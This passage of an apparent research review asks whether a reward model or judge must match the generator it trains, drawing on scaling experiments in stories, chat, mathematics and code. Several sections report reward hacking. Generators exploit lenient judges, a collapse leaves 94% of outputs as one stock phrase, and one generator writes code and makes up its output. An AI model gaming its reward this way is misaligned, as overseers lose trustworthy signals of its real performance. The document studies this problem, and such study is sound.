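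The likely reason is that weak generators make mistakes that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators make fewer of these, but they may overlook a case early on and reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution reads well from start to finish.

Averaged over all problems, verifiers that solved more problems were also better judges, but the relationship varied with difficulty. The study measures judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%.

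| Average success rate on the problems | How judging improved with the verifier's own ability |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly improved in the other areas |
| 40% to 50% (medium) | Rose steadily, with correlations above 0.9 |
| 80% to 90% (easy) | Rose steadily, then sharply once the verifier's own success rate passed about 90% |

On hard problems about written passages and science, verifiers did worse than guessing, and better problem-solvers were no exception.

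A weak verifier can nevertheless do as well as a strong one in some conditions, mostly because neither helps much there. When the study used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o to filter solutions to math problems, the difference between them shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones and with strong generators. Filtering a strong generator's solutions with either verifier raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points.

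Verification helped most when the verifier was strong and the generator was of weak to medium strength. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. The results support something close to the parity claim for problems of medium difficulty, but on very hard problems even a better problem-solver is often a poor judge.

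### A small reward model against large judges

The judges in these two studies were general-purpose models working from a prompt. A model trained on preferences can do much better than you would expect from its size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They trained eight reward models, mostly on the best 26 million pairs, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. People labeled a small part of the data, and language models labeled much more of it, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Reward models from earlier rounds helped identify which pairs needed checking.

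The main 8B model beat much larger judges on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues list these scores:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
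| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could surely write better responses to most of these prompts than an 8B model could. If the parity claim held for general ability, they would also be the better judges, but on average they weren't.

Two domains, safety and staying on topic, account for 4.4 of the 8B model's 4.6-point lead over Gemini, and both depend heavily on learning a standard. In the safety domain, the judge has to decide when an assistant should refuse a request. A capable judge can understand the text and still lose points because its standard for refusal differs from the benchmark's. For the topic domain, the researchers made the bad responses by slightly altering the prompt, so that a well-written response would answer the wrong question. A reward model can learn from examples to spot such mismatches without being able to write a good response itself.

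A standard is less useful in mathematics, where Gemini led by 12.2 points. The domain has only 183 prompts, but the lead amounts to about 22 of them, too many to be chance. Mathematical ability differs from general strength, though, since Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the 8B model.

Newer scores do not change the ranking in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental 8B version that added pairs their curation had rejected, with the labels reversed. It averaged 86.5 overall and scored 83.1 in mathematics, where it was still well below Gemini. But both general-purpose models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, which may judge better in every domain.

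JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions, shows a similar division. The main 8B model scored 76.6% on knowledge questions, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting. But o3-mini led 89.8% to 75.5% in reasoning and 100% to 78.6% in coding. The exception was mathematics, where the 8B model led 89.3% to 87.5%, but these percentages fit a set of only 56 pairs, so the difference is probably a single pair. The knowledge result is less surprising given that o3-mini is a relatively small model built for reasoning.

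### What preference data can and cannot supply

The other Skywork models give a better test of understanding, because every model in the next table was trained on the same 26 million pairs. The models differ in size and in the language model family they started from.

| Starting model | Factuality | Mathematics | Staying on topic | RewardBench 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.2 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 61.3 |
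| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 72.7 | 88.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 73.2 | 96.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 77.0 | 96.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2 | 69.4 | 96.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 84.1 |

Model size mattered even with this much preference data. Factuality scores rose by more than 20 points from the smallest to the largest model in each family, as one would expect if judging facts takes knowledge and larger models store more of it. Scores for staying on topic improved little beyond 3 or 4 billion parameters, so a smaller model seems to be enough for that skill.

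In mathematics, the family of the starting model mattered as much as its size. The reward model built from Qwen3-0.6B scored higher than the one built from Llama-3.2-3B, a model five times larger, but was 18 points worse on factuality. Malik and colleagues also found that their reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for its mathematics, beat 70B reward models built from Llama. The choice of preference data made no clear difference. A reward model apparently inherits much of its mathematical judgment from its starting model, and parameter count is a poor guide to how much it inherits.

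Preference data can still improve a reward model a lot if the labels are good. In an early version of the Skywork experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the initial reward model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier 70B one on average. The labeling method also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines, other language models and code execution, the score rose to 74.2.

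Labels that people have checked in this way probably teach a reward model to give more weight to accuracy and less to confident prose. But if grading an answer to a new question requires a fact the model has never encountered, the labels can't supply it.

A high static score may also reflect shortcuts. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a very simple classifier to tell right proofs from wrong ones, using only a numerical summary of each problem and proof from a 0.6B model. It reached 75.3% accuracy on a public test set, over five points better than Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested an untrained rule that rejected any proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and otherwise accepted only proofs containing three hyphens in a row. It got 65.1%, more than GPT-4.1, because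 language models often fail at geometry and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the right proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

RewardBench 2 could contain subtler shortcuts. Malik and colleagues made some of the wrong responses in its factuality domain by telling language models to insert small factual errors, and deliberate errors may differ in style from unintended ones. If they do, a reward model trained on millions of pairs would probably detect the difference. This might be part of the reason an 8B model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on factuality, but nobody has tested it.

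Mahdavi and colleagues tested what a judge learns from graded proofs by training a 30B Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning to predict human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. The model's F1 score on a separate set of competition proofs rose from 37 to 69. The researchers then gave it solutions to problems with known numerical answers. Each generator contributed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so the judge could not tell from the topic or the generator's style which were right. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer was 60.4% before training and 62.6% after, a difference within the noise. The judge had probably learned to recognize incomplete or badly justified proofs without getting any better at the mathematics.

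## What happens in training when the reward model is larger or smaller

A reward model that grades a fixed set of responses well may still train a poor generator, because the generator changes in response to its scores. A more direct test of the parity claim is to train the same generator with reward models of different sizes and compare the results. If a reward model only needs to match the generator, making it larger should help until the two are equal and help little after that, but if more understanding is better even past that point, the gains should continue. These experiments all vary parameter count, so they do not isolate understanding.

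### Judges of short stories

The fullest experiment is on creative writing, where no program can check whether a response is right. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and used them to train Qwen3 generators with 0.6 to 8 billion.

The researchers fine-tuned a 32B model on 21,000 pairs of stories written for the same prompt, using Reddit readers' votes to decide which story was better. This model served as the gold evaluator and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 other pairs, and the researchers trained the smaller judges on those labels.

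Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges give a letter, A or B, and learned by imitating the gold evaluator's choices. Reasoning judges write an argument before the letter and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice.

The generators learned by online DPO. For each prompt, the generator wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. Unless the two verdicts cancelled out, the stories became a new training pair. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers saved a sample of the generator's stories. The gold evaluator compared samples from different runs and stages, and the results gave each one an Elo rating, as in chess. If two samples are $d$ points apart, the gold evaluator should prefer a story from the higher-rated one with probability

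$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

### Gains past equal size

A 4B generator reached these ratings with judges of its own size and larger. The averages cover the five best samples from each run.

| Judge | Answer-only, peak | Answer-only, average | Reasoning, peak | Reasoning, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1488 | 1467 | about 1350 | about 1330 |
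| 8B | 1549 | 1513 | 1507 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1719 | 1630 | 1451 | 1437 |

With answer-only judges, results kept improving as the judge grew well beyond the generator's size. The 14B judge led the 4B judge by 231 points, which means the gold evaluator would prefer the best stories from the 14B judge's generator over those from the 4B judge's about 79% of the time. Answer-only judges smaller than the generator did worse than the 4B judge. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B.

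Raychev and colleagues summarized all 16 combinations of generator, judge size and judge type with a fitted formula. For answer-only judges, it amounts to

$$\text{rating} = \text{constant} + 176 \log_2(\text{generator size}) + 136 \log_2(\text{judge size})$$

Doubling the generator therefore adds 176 points, and doubling the judge adds 136. With reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, but it has six coefficients for 16 data points. It also assumes that every doubling adds the same amount, so it can't reveal a threshold. In the actual ratings, moving from a 4B to an 8B answer-only judge added 46 points to the average, a third of what the formula predicts, while moving from 8B to 14B, which is less than a doubling, added 117. The formula's typical error is 51 points and each combination had only one run, so a small change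 in the trend at 4B could easily go unnoticed, although the ratings kept rising beyond that size.

The highest-rated generator was an 8B model trained with an answer-only judge half its size, and its rating peaked at 1736. The rating measures final quality, not improvement, and an 8B model presumably writes better stories than a 4B one before any training, so this result doesn't show that the smaller judge was better for training.

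It also isn't clear whether the generator or the judge should get extra parameters. With answer-only judges, an 8B generator and a 4B judge averaged 1645, while a 4B generator and an 8B judge averaged 1513. With reasoning judges, the second pairing did better, averaging 1488 against 1402.

### Accurate judges that trained worse generators

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size. Reinforcement learning had raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But generators trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched combinations. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points, and in five the gap was larger than random variation in the comparisons would explain. Generators trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, losing an average of 130 points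 by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

Static accuracy was misleading even when comparing versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a generator. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the step 250 version produced the better generator.

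In one run with a 4B reasoning judge and a 4B generator, the generator's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and are not on the same scale as those in the table.) By step 460, a generator trained with an ordinary Qwen3 4B judge, which had no training on stories, had a higher gold rating of 542.

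The researchers suggest, but did not test, that because the reward depended only on the final letter, the reasoning judges learned arguments that gave the right choice for Reddit stories but failed on the generator's stories. The two kinds of judge also learned in different ways, so the result is not evidence against reasoning in general.

A judge's usefulness depends on more than its size. With a 4B generator and a 14B judge, switching from a reasoning judge to an answer-only one raised the peak by 268 points, while enlarging the answer-only judge from 4B to 14B raised it by 231.

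### Larger generators with the same reward model

If a reward model must understand text as well as the generator it scores, a generator should outgrow a reward model of fixed size, and larger generators should do so sooner. Training with a 4B reasoning judge roughly fit this pattern. The 0.6B and 1.7B generators peaked near the end of training, the 4B generator near step 320, and the 8B generator near step 130. The 8B generator still had the highest peak of the four, but it had much more training left in which to decline.

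This is the study's best evidence for the parity claim, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish that the larger generators were exploiting the judge's weaknesses. With a 4B answer-only judge, the same size as the reasoning judge, the 8B generator didn't peak until step 450. A 4B judge can therefore keep improving an 8B generator for much longer than the reasoning judge did, so the early peak probably has more to do with the reasoning judge's training than with its size.

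*Does RLHF Scale?*, an older study, found a similar pattern in mathematics, science and programming. With a 32B reward model, the average gain from training fell from 4.4% for a 9B generator to 1.9% for a 200B one. Having a reward model smaller than the generator may explain some of this drop but not all of it, because the gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, which was never smaller than the generator. A larger generator starts with higher scores and probably has less to gain.

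### How far to trust the story ratings

The gold evaluator is a Qwen3 model, like the judges, and the judges were trained on its labels. A larger judge may just be better at reproducing the gold evaluator's preferences, including the odd ones. In that case, some of the gain from using a judge larger than the generator would come from a closer match to the gold evaluator, not from better stories.

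Raychev and colleagues checked some of their results with another judge, Qwen3-235B. In 42 of 80 cases, it chose stories from generators with answer-only judges over stories from generators with reasoning judges, a margin that chance would often produce. The check did not compare judges of different sizes, so the evidence for gains from making the judge larger than the generator comes only from the gold evaluator. Qwen3-235B also belongs to the same model family, and no people rated the stories.

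A more obvious reason for doubt is that 94% of the stories began with the same line at the peak of the run with a 4B generator and a 4B answer-only judge. The gold evaluator compares stories in pairs, so it can rate a story highly without penalizing the generator for writing nearly the same one every time. A human editor who read many of these stories would probably rate them lower.

In a separate set of comparisons, lowering the drift penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to over 1100. The main experiments used 0.02, so the effect of judge size might differ with a weaker or stronger penalty.

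### Better answers or longer ones

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did a similar experiment with ordinary reward models. They trained four, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same 7B generator with GRPO. The smallest was the same size as the generator, and the largest was about ten times bigger.

The generators were evaluated on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, with a strong language model comparing their responses to those of a baseline model. Such judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses, so ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score, which is statistically adjusted for length and formatting. The generator trained with the 72B reward model had the best style-controlled score. The one trained with the 7B reward model scored much lower with style control than without it,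 and it raised its reward largely by writing longer responses. Response length was far more stable with the 72B reward model.

This is evidence that equal size isn't enough. A 7B reward model apparently learned that longer responses were often better, but couldn't reliably detect when the extra length added nothing. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the reward models themselves. The smaller ones gave more weight to a response's style and less to its quality. This weakness hardly showed in static accuracy, as the 7B model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the 72B model scored 95.2%.

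The larger reward model also helped in mathematics, even though the researchers had removed mathematical prompts from this stage of training. The generator scored about 3 percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a high-school competition, with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one. In programming, the difference was less than a point. A likely explanation is that training with a better reward model does less damage to the generator's reasoning, or makes the generator less verbose. It probably doesn't teach the generator new mathematics.

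The 7B reward model also required more care. Without extra measures, training was stable for only about 350 steps. Averaging the loss over each response first, so that long responses counted no more than short ones, extended this to 550 steps. Squeezing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1 extended it to 950. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then to 50.8, while the style-controlled score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 and then fell to 45.8. The last stretch of training seems to have improved the style of the responses more than their substance. Training with the 72B reward model was stable without these measures, but that test used a different generator, with 8 billion parameters.

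### Reasoning, preferences and images

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, a larger reward model helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The researchers trained a 9B generator with reward models of 9B and 32B, using the same training data for both. These are the results of PPO when the generator wrote four responses to each prompt:

| Test | Before PPO | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
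| Mathematics (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model raised scores by one or two points in mathematics and science, barely raised them in programming, and slightly lowered them in general knowledge. When the generator wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the larger model's average advantage fell from 1.2 points to 0.6.

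On AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well a model meets users' requests, training with the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. The paper suggests that the larger one had overfitted to noise in the human preferences. Preferences are inconsistent, unlike the right-or-wrong labels used for reasoning tasks, and a larger network can memorize more of these inconsistencies. But the NVIDIA experiment, which used larger reward models and different preference data, found the opposite for chat, so a larger reward model doesn't always do worse there.

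*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that enlarging the reward model improved best-of-N sampling more than it improved PPO training. The 70B reward models were better than the 13B ones at choosing among finished responses, but only the one trained on UltraFeedback data produced a better generator overall when used in PPO. A 70B model trained on a larger mixture of data did not.

A more recent experiment found a steadier effect. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a 7B generator learned to answer questions about images and to decide when to use tools such as zooming in. The researchers varied only the size of the reward model, a Qwen2.5 model. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the generator scored 69.1 before training. It reached 80.1 with the 7B reward model, 85.9 with 14B, 88.0 with 32B and 90.1 with 72B. Most of the gain came from having any reward model, and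 each increase in size added less than that, but scores kept rising up to ten times the generator's size. These reward models process only text, so the larger ones can't have been better at seeing the images.

### Where a small judge was enough

Some recent experiments found no advantage in a larger judge. In most of them, the judge used a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B generator to answer science questions. For each criterion, a small classifier used the judge's internal state to estimate the probability that the response met it. The classifiers learned from labels by GPT-4o, which also gave the final scores. The generator scored 0.232 before training.

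| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Generator's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Larger judges agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed responses. But the best judge for training was less than half the generator's size, and the largest was the worst. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges scored many of the generator's responses close to the maximum, which left little difference between the scores for GRPO to use. This is the problem of low reward variance again, and judges that agreed better with GPT-4o seem to have made it worse.

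*EvoLM* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8B generator that also wrote the rubrics. With judges from 0.6B to 32B, the generator's average score was highest, at 69.3%, with the 1.7B judge. It was 67.9% with the 0.6B judge and between 66.5% and 69.0% with judges larger than 1.7B. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 34.0% for the 0.6B judge to 62.3% for a 14B one, so a much more accurate judge made almost no difference to training. One explanation in the paper is that a capable judge can interpret a vague criterion, which puts less pressure on the generator to write precise ones. The generator also supplied much of the understanding when it wrote the rubrics.

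*QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32B judge, a 235B judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 trained generators of comparable quality when all three used the same rubrics.

But judges can be too small. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learns to find relevant information in a network of linked facts, with a language model scoring the paths it takes. The agent trained with an 8B judge did worse than an existing method. A 24B judge gave much better results, and a 128B judge was only marginally better than that. The 8B judge was the most generous of the three and the 128B judge the strictest, so the agent may have learned to exploit the 8B judge's overly generous scores.

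A reward model's training can also matter more than its size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a type of reward model that is also pretrained to tell the outputs of different generators apart. A Llama 3.1 generator trained with the 7B version scored 6.7% higher across 20 benchmarks than one trained with a 72B reward model. POLAR had an advantage in this comparison because it was given a reference response for every prompt and the 72B model was not. Size still mattered within the POLAR family, where the 1.8B and 7B versions did about equally well on fixed preferences but the 7B version was clearly better when used to train a generator.

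*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports the most extreme case, in which preference labels from a 125-million-parameter model worked about as well as labels from GPT-4. Training on fixed labels is a much easier test of the judge, though, because the generator can't search for responses that the judge overrates.

### A threshold at equal size

The table compares the main experiments by task.

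| Task | Study | Generator | Reward models | Effect of a larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Raychev and colleagues | 4B | 0.6B to 14B | Large gains past equal size with answer-only judges, uneven with reasoning judges |
| Chat | Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B to 72B | Best with 72B, with less padding |
| Chat in Chinese | *Does RLHF Scale?* | 9B | 9B and 32B | Worse with 32B |
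| Mathematics | Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B to 72B | About 3 points |
| Mathematics and science | *Does RLHF Scale?* | 9B | 9B and 32B | 1 to 3 points |
| Programming | Both of these | 7B and 9B | 7B to 72B | Less than 1 point in most runs |
| Questions about images | *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* | 7B | 7B to 72B | Steady gains that get smaller |
| Science with rubrics | Xie and colleagues | 4B | 0.6B to 8B | Best with 1.7B |
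| General tasks with rubrics | *EvoLM* | 8B | 0.6B to 32B | Nearly flat, best with 1.7B |

None of these experiments shows a threshold at equal size. Several couldn't have shown one, because their smallest reward model was already as large as the generator, but they do show that gains can continue beyond that size. The three that also tested smaller reward models had conflicting results on the effect of size, but in none of them did performance jump when the reward model reached the generator's size and then level off.

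Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate a judge's own ability from its lead over the generator. Wang trained 0.5B and 1.5B generators on GSM8K with GRPO, using judges that had to decide whether a solution was correct without seeing the right answer. Over training, the judges accepted more and more wrong solutions. The table shows how much this acceptance rose for three judges from the same family as the generators, where 0 means the judge accepted no more of the wrong solutions than at the start and 1 means it accepted all of them.

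| Judge | 0.5B generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Relative size was not decisive. Both generators fooled the 1.5B judge almost completely, although one was the same size as the judge and the other was a third of its size. The 7B judge held up about equally well against both, although it was about 15 times larger than one and only 5 times larger than the other. A 0.6B judge from the Qwen3 family, paired with the 1.5B generator, did no worse than the 1.5B judge, but the 1.5B judge's result left almost no room to do worse.

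The judge's own size wasn't decisive either. With the 0.5B generator, an 8B Llama judge reached 0.67 and a 7B OLMo 2 judge reached 0.85, both far above the 7B Qwen judge. Across the 12 pairings, how far the generator eventually fooled the judge correlated more strongly with the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones before training (−0.69) than with its lead over the generator (−0.30), though Wang could not establish statistically that the two correlations differ. The only judge smaller than its generator solved about as many problems as the generator did, so the test did not include a judge that clearly understood less than its generator.

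## Whether a generator exploits a reward model that understands less

A reward model that understands less than the generator will make mistakes, but how much they harm training depends more on their kind than their frequency. A generator can learn well despite frequent random mistakes, while a rare mistake can ruin training if the generator learns to cause it.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts a share $f$ of the wrong responses and rejects a share $m$ of the right ones. If its errors depend only on whether the response is right, the average reward follows a formula that Gupta and Joshi use in their survey:

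$$\text{expected reward} = f + (1 - f - m) \times \text{true reward}$$

The true reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, a wrong response earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 0.9. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favours right responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant $f$, so the generator should learn more slowly but in the right direction. The signal disappears if $f + m = 1$ and favours wrong responses if $f + m > 1$.

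Generators can tolerate a lot of this noise. In an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which leaves a signal of only 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Tolerance also depends on the generator, since Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though the formula still gives a signal of 0.4.

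How the errors are spread also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write short Python programs, using unit tests (small checks of what a program returns) as the verifier. In some runs, they reversed the test results for a problem's entire group of responses. Doing this 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty allows for a drop of nearly three. Reversing the results for individual responses only 10% of the time lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

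A likely reason is that reversing the rewards for a whole group reverses every update to the generator from that group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one. Reversing the reward for a single response instead corrupts its ranking against the others in the group.

### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that $f$ stays the same during training. Suppose a verifier accepts every response containing a certain phrase but otherwise judges correctly, and that 5% of responses contain the phrase, whether right or wrong. The generator is right 20% of the time. At the start $f$ is 0.05 and $m$ is 0, so the formula gives a nearly perfect signal of 0.95. But a response with the phrase always earns 1, while one without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains it, $f$ has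 risen to 1, all responses earn the same reward and learning stops.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors like this on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can check the answer. They planted errors in the program and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. When they trained with a correct program, both generators' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

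Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, as random errors did. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one generator switched to Chinese and the other learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

Wrongly accepting answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, true accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off well below its usual peak. When it accepted any response containing a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 64.3% when the word was a common conversational opening, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The generator still worked through the sum after using that word. When the word was one associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the generator learned to write code and make up the code's output.

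Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than their group the responses containing a trigger truly are, on average. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value did no harm, because the generator used them even less as it improved. A flaw in a reward model therefore matters only if the generator tends to produce responses that trigger it.

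A verifier's error rate before training was a poor guide to the outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse generator, probably because it kept pushing the answers in one direction. Using the correct verifier at every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

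The verifier in these experiments was a program with a planted fault, so the experiments did not vary understanding. Language models have similar faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which judges received a single symbol or a stock phrase in place of a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When researchers trained a generator with a susceptible judge, 94% of the generator's outputs became one such phrase. A 70B model surely understands enough to see that a stock phrase solves nothing, so a lack of understanding probably does not explain these failures.

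### A 4B and a 30B verifier

Plesner and colleagues also trained their 8B generator with real judges. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The generator scored 0.487 before training, and they measured its progress with the actual tests.

| Verifier during training | Best score | Final score | Step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
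| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 | 209 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 | 179 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 | 39 |

With the 4B verifier, the generator's performance peaked early and then declined while the verifier's scores kept rising. Both verifiers recognized more than 90% of the correct results, but a smaller share of the results the 4B verifier accepted were correct. One would expect this pattern if the verifier were too lenient and the generator exploited it.

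The result fits the parity claim, since one verifier was half the generator's size and the other was larger. But each verifier had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference between the verifiers caused the gap. The 30B model's size is also ambiguous, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It may have done better because it knew more about code, or because its errors happened to be harder to exploit.

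### The gold and proxy curves

The standard example of a generator exploiting its reward model comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used the 6B InstructGPT reward model as the gold evaluator and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for pairs of responses. Then they optimized generators against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

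They measured how far optimization had moved the generator by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

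For PPO, $\alpha$ was about the same for every reward model, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The PPO formula has zero slope at its peak, $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when $d$ is 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes later, when $d$ is 4.5. A larger reward model thus allows more training before its errors start to lower the gold score. The curve of $\beta$ against reward model size has no break where the reward model reaches the generator's size, although only the largest of these reward models was bigger than the main 1.2B generator.

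More training data also raised the gold score, as larger reward models did, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on comparisons not used in training would withstand optimization equally well, whether size or data had produced that loss. This makes the reward model's quality a more plausible cause than its parameter count.

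Gao and colleagues also compared 1.2B and 6B generators. They had expected the larger one to exploit the reward model sooner, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less. The reward model in the main comparison had 12 million parameters, 100 times fewer than the smaller generator and 500 times fewer than the larger.

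A repeat of the test with a 3B reward model gave similar results. This second test is more useful for the parity claim because the reward model was larger than one generator and smaller than the other. If generators began exploiting a reward model once they were larger than it, the 6B generator should have peaked much earlier than the smaller one, and it did not.

Gao and colleagues tested only two generator sizes, and they describe this part of the work as brief. The gold evaluator was also from the same model family, so it would have missed any errors it shared with the proxies.

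### A weak verifier and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the reward model gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training verifier marked as met. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same.

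Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses on the same rubrics, but their verdicts were not used in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training verifier that all three judges rejected. This is a cautious measure of wrong credit, because one judge agreeing with the verifier was enough to keep a criterion from counting as wrongly credited.

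| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
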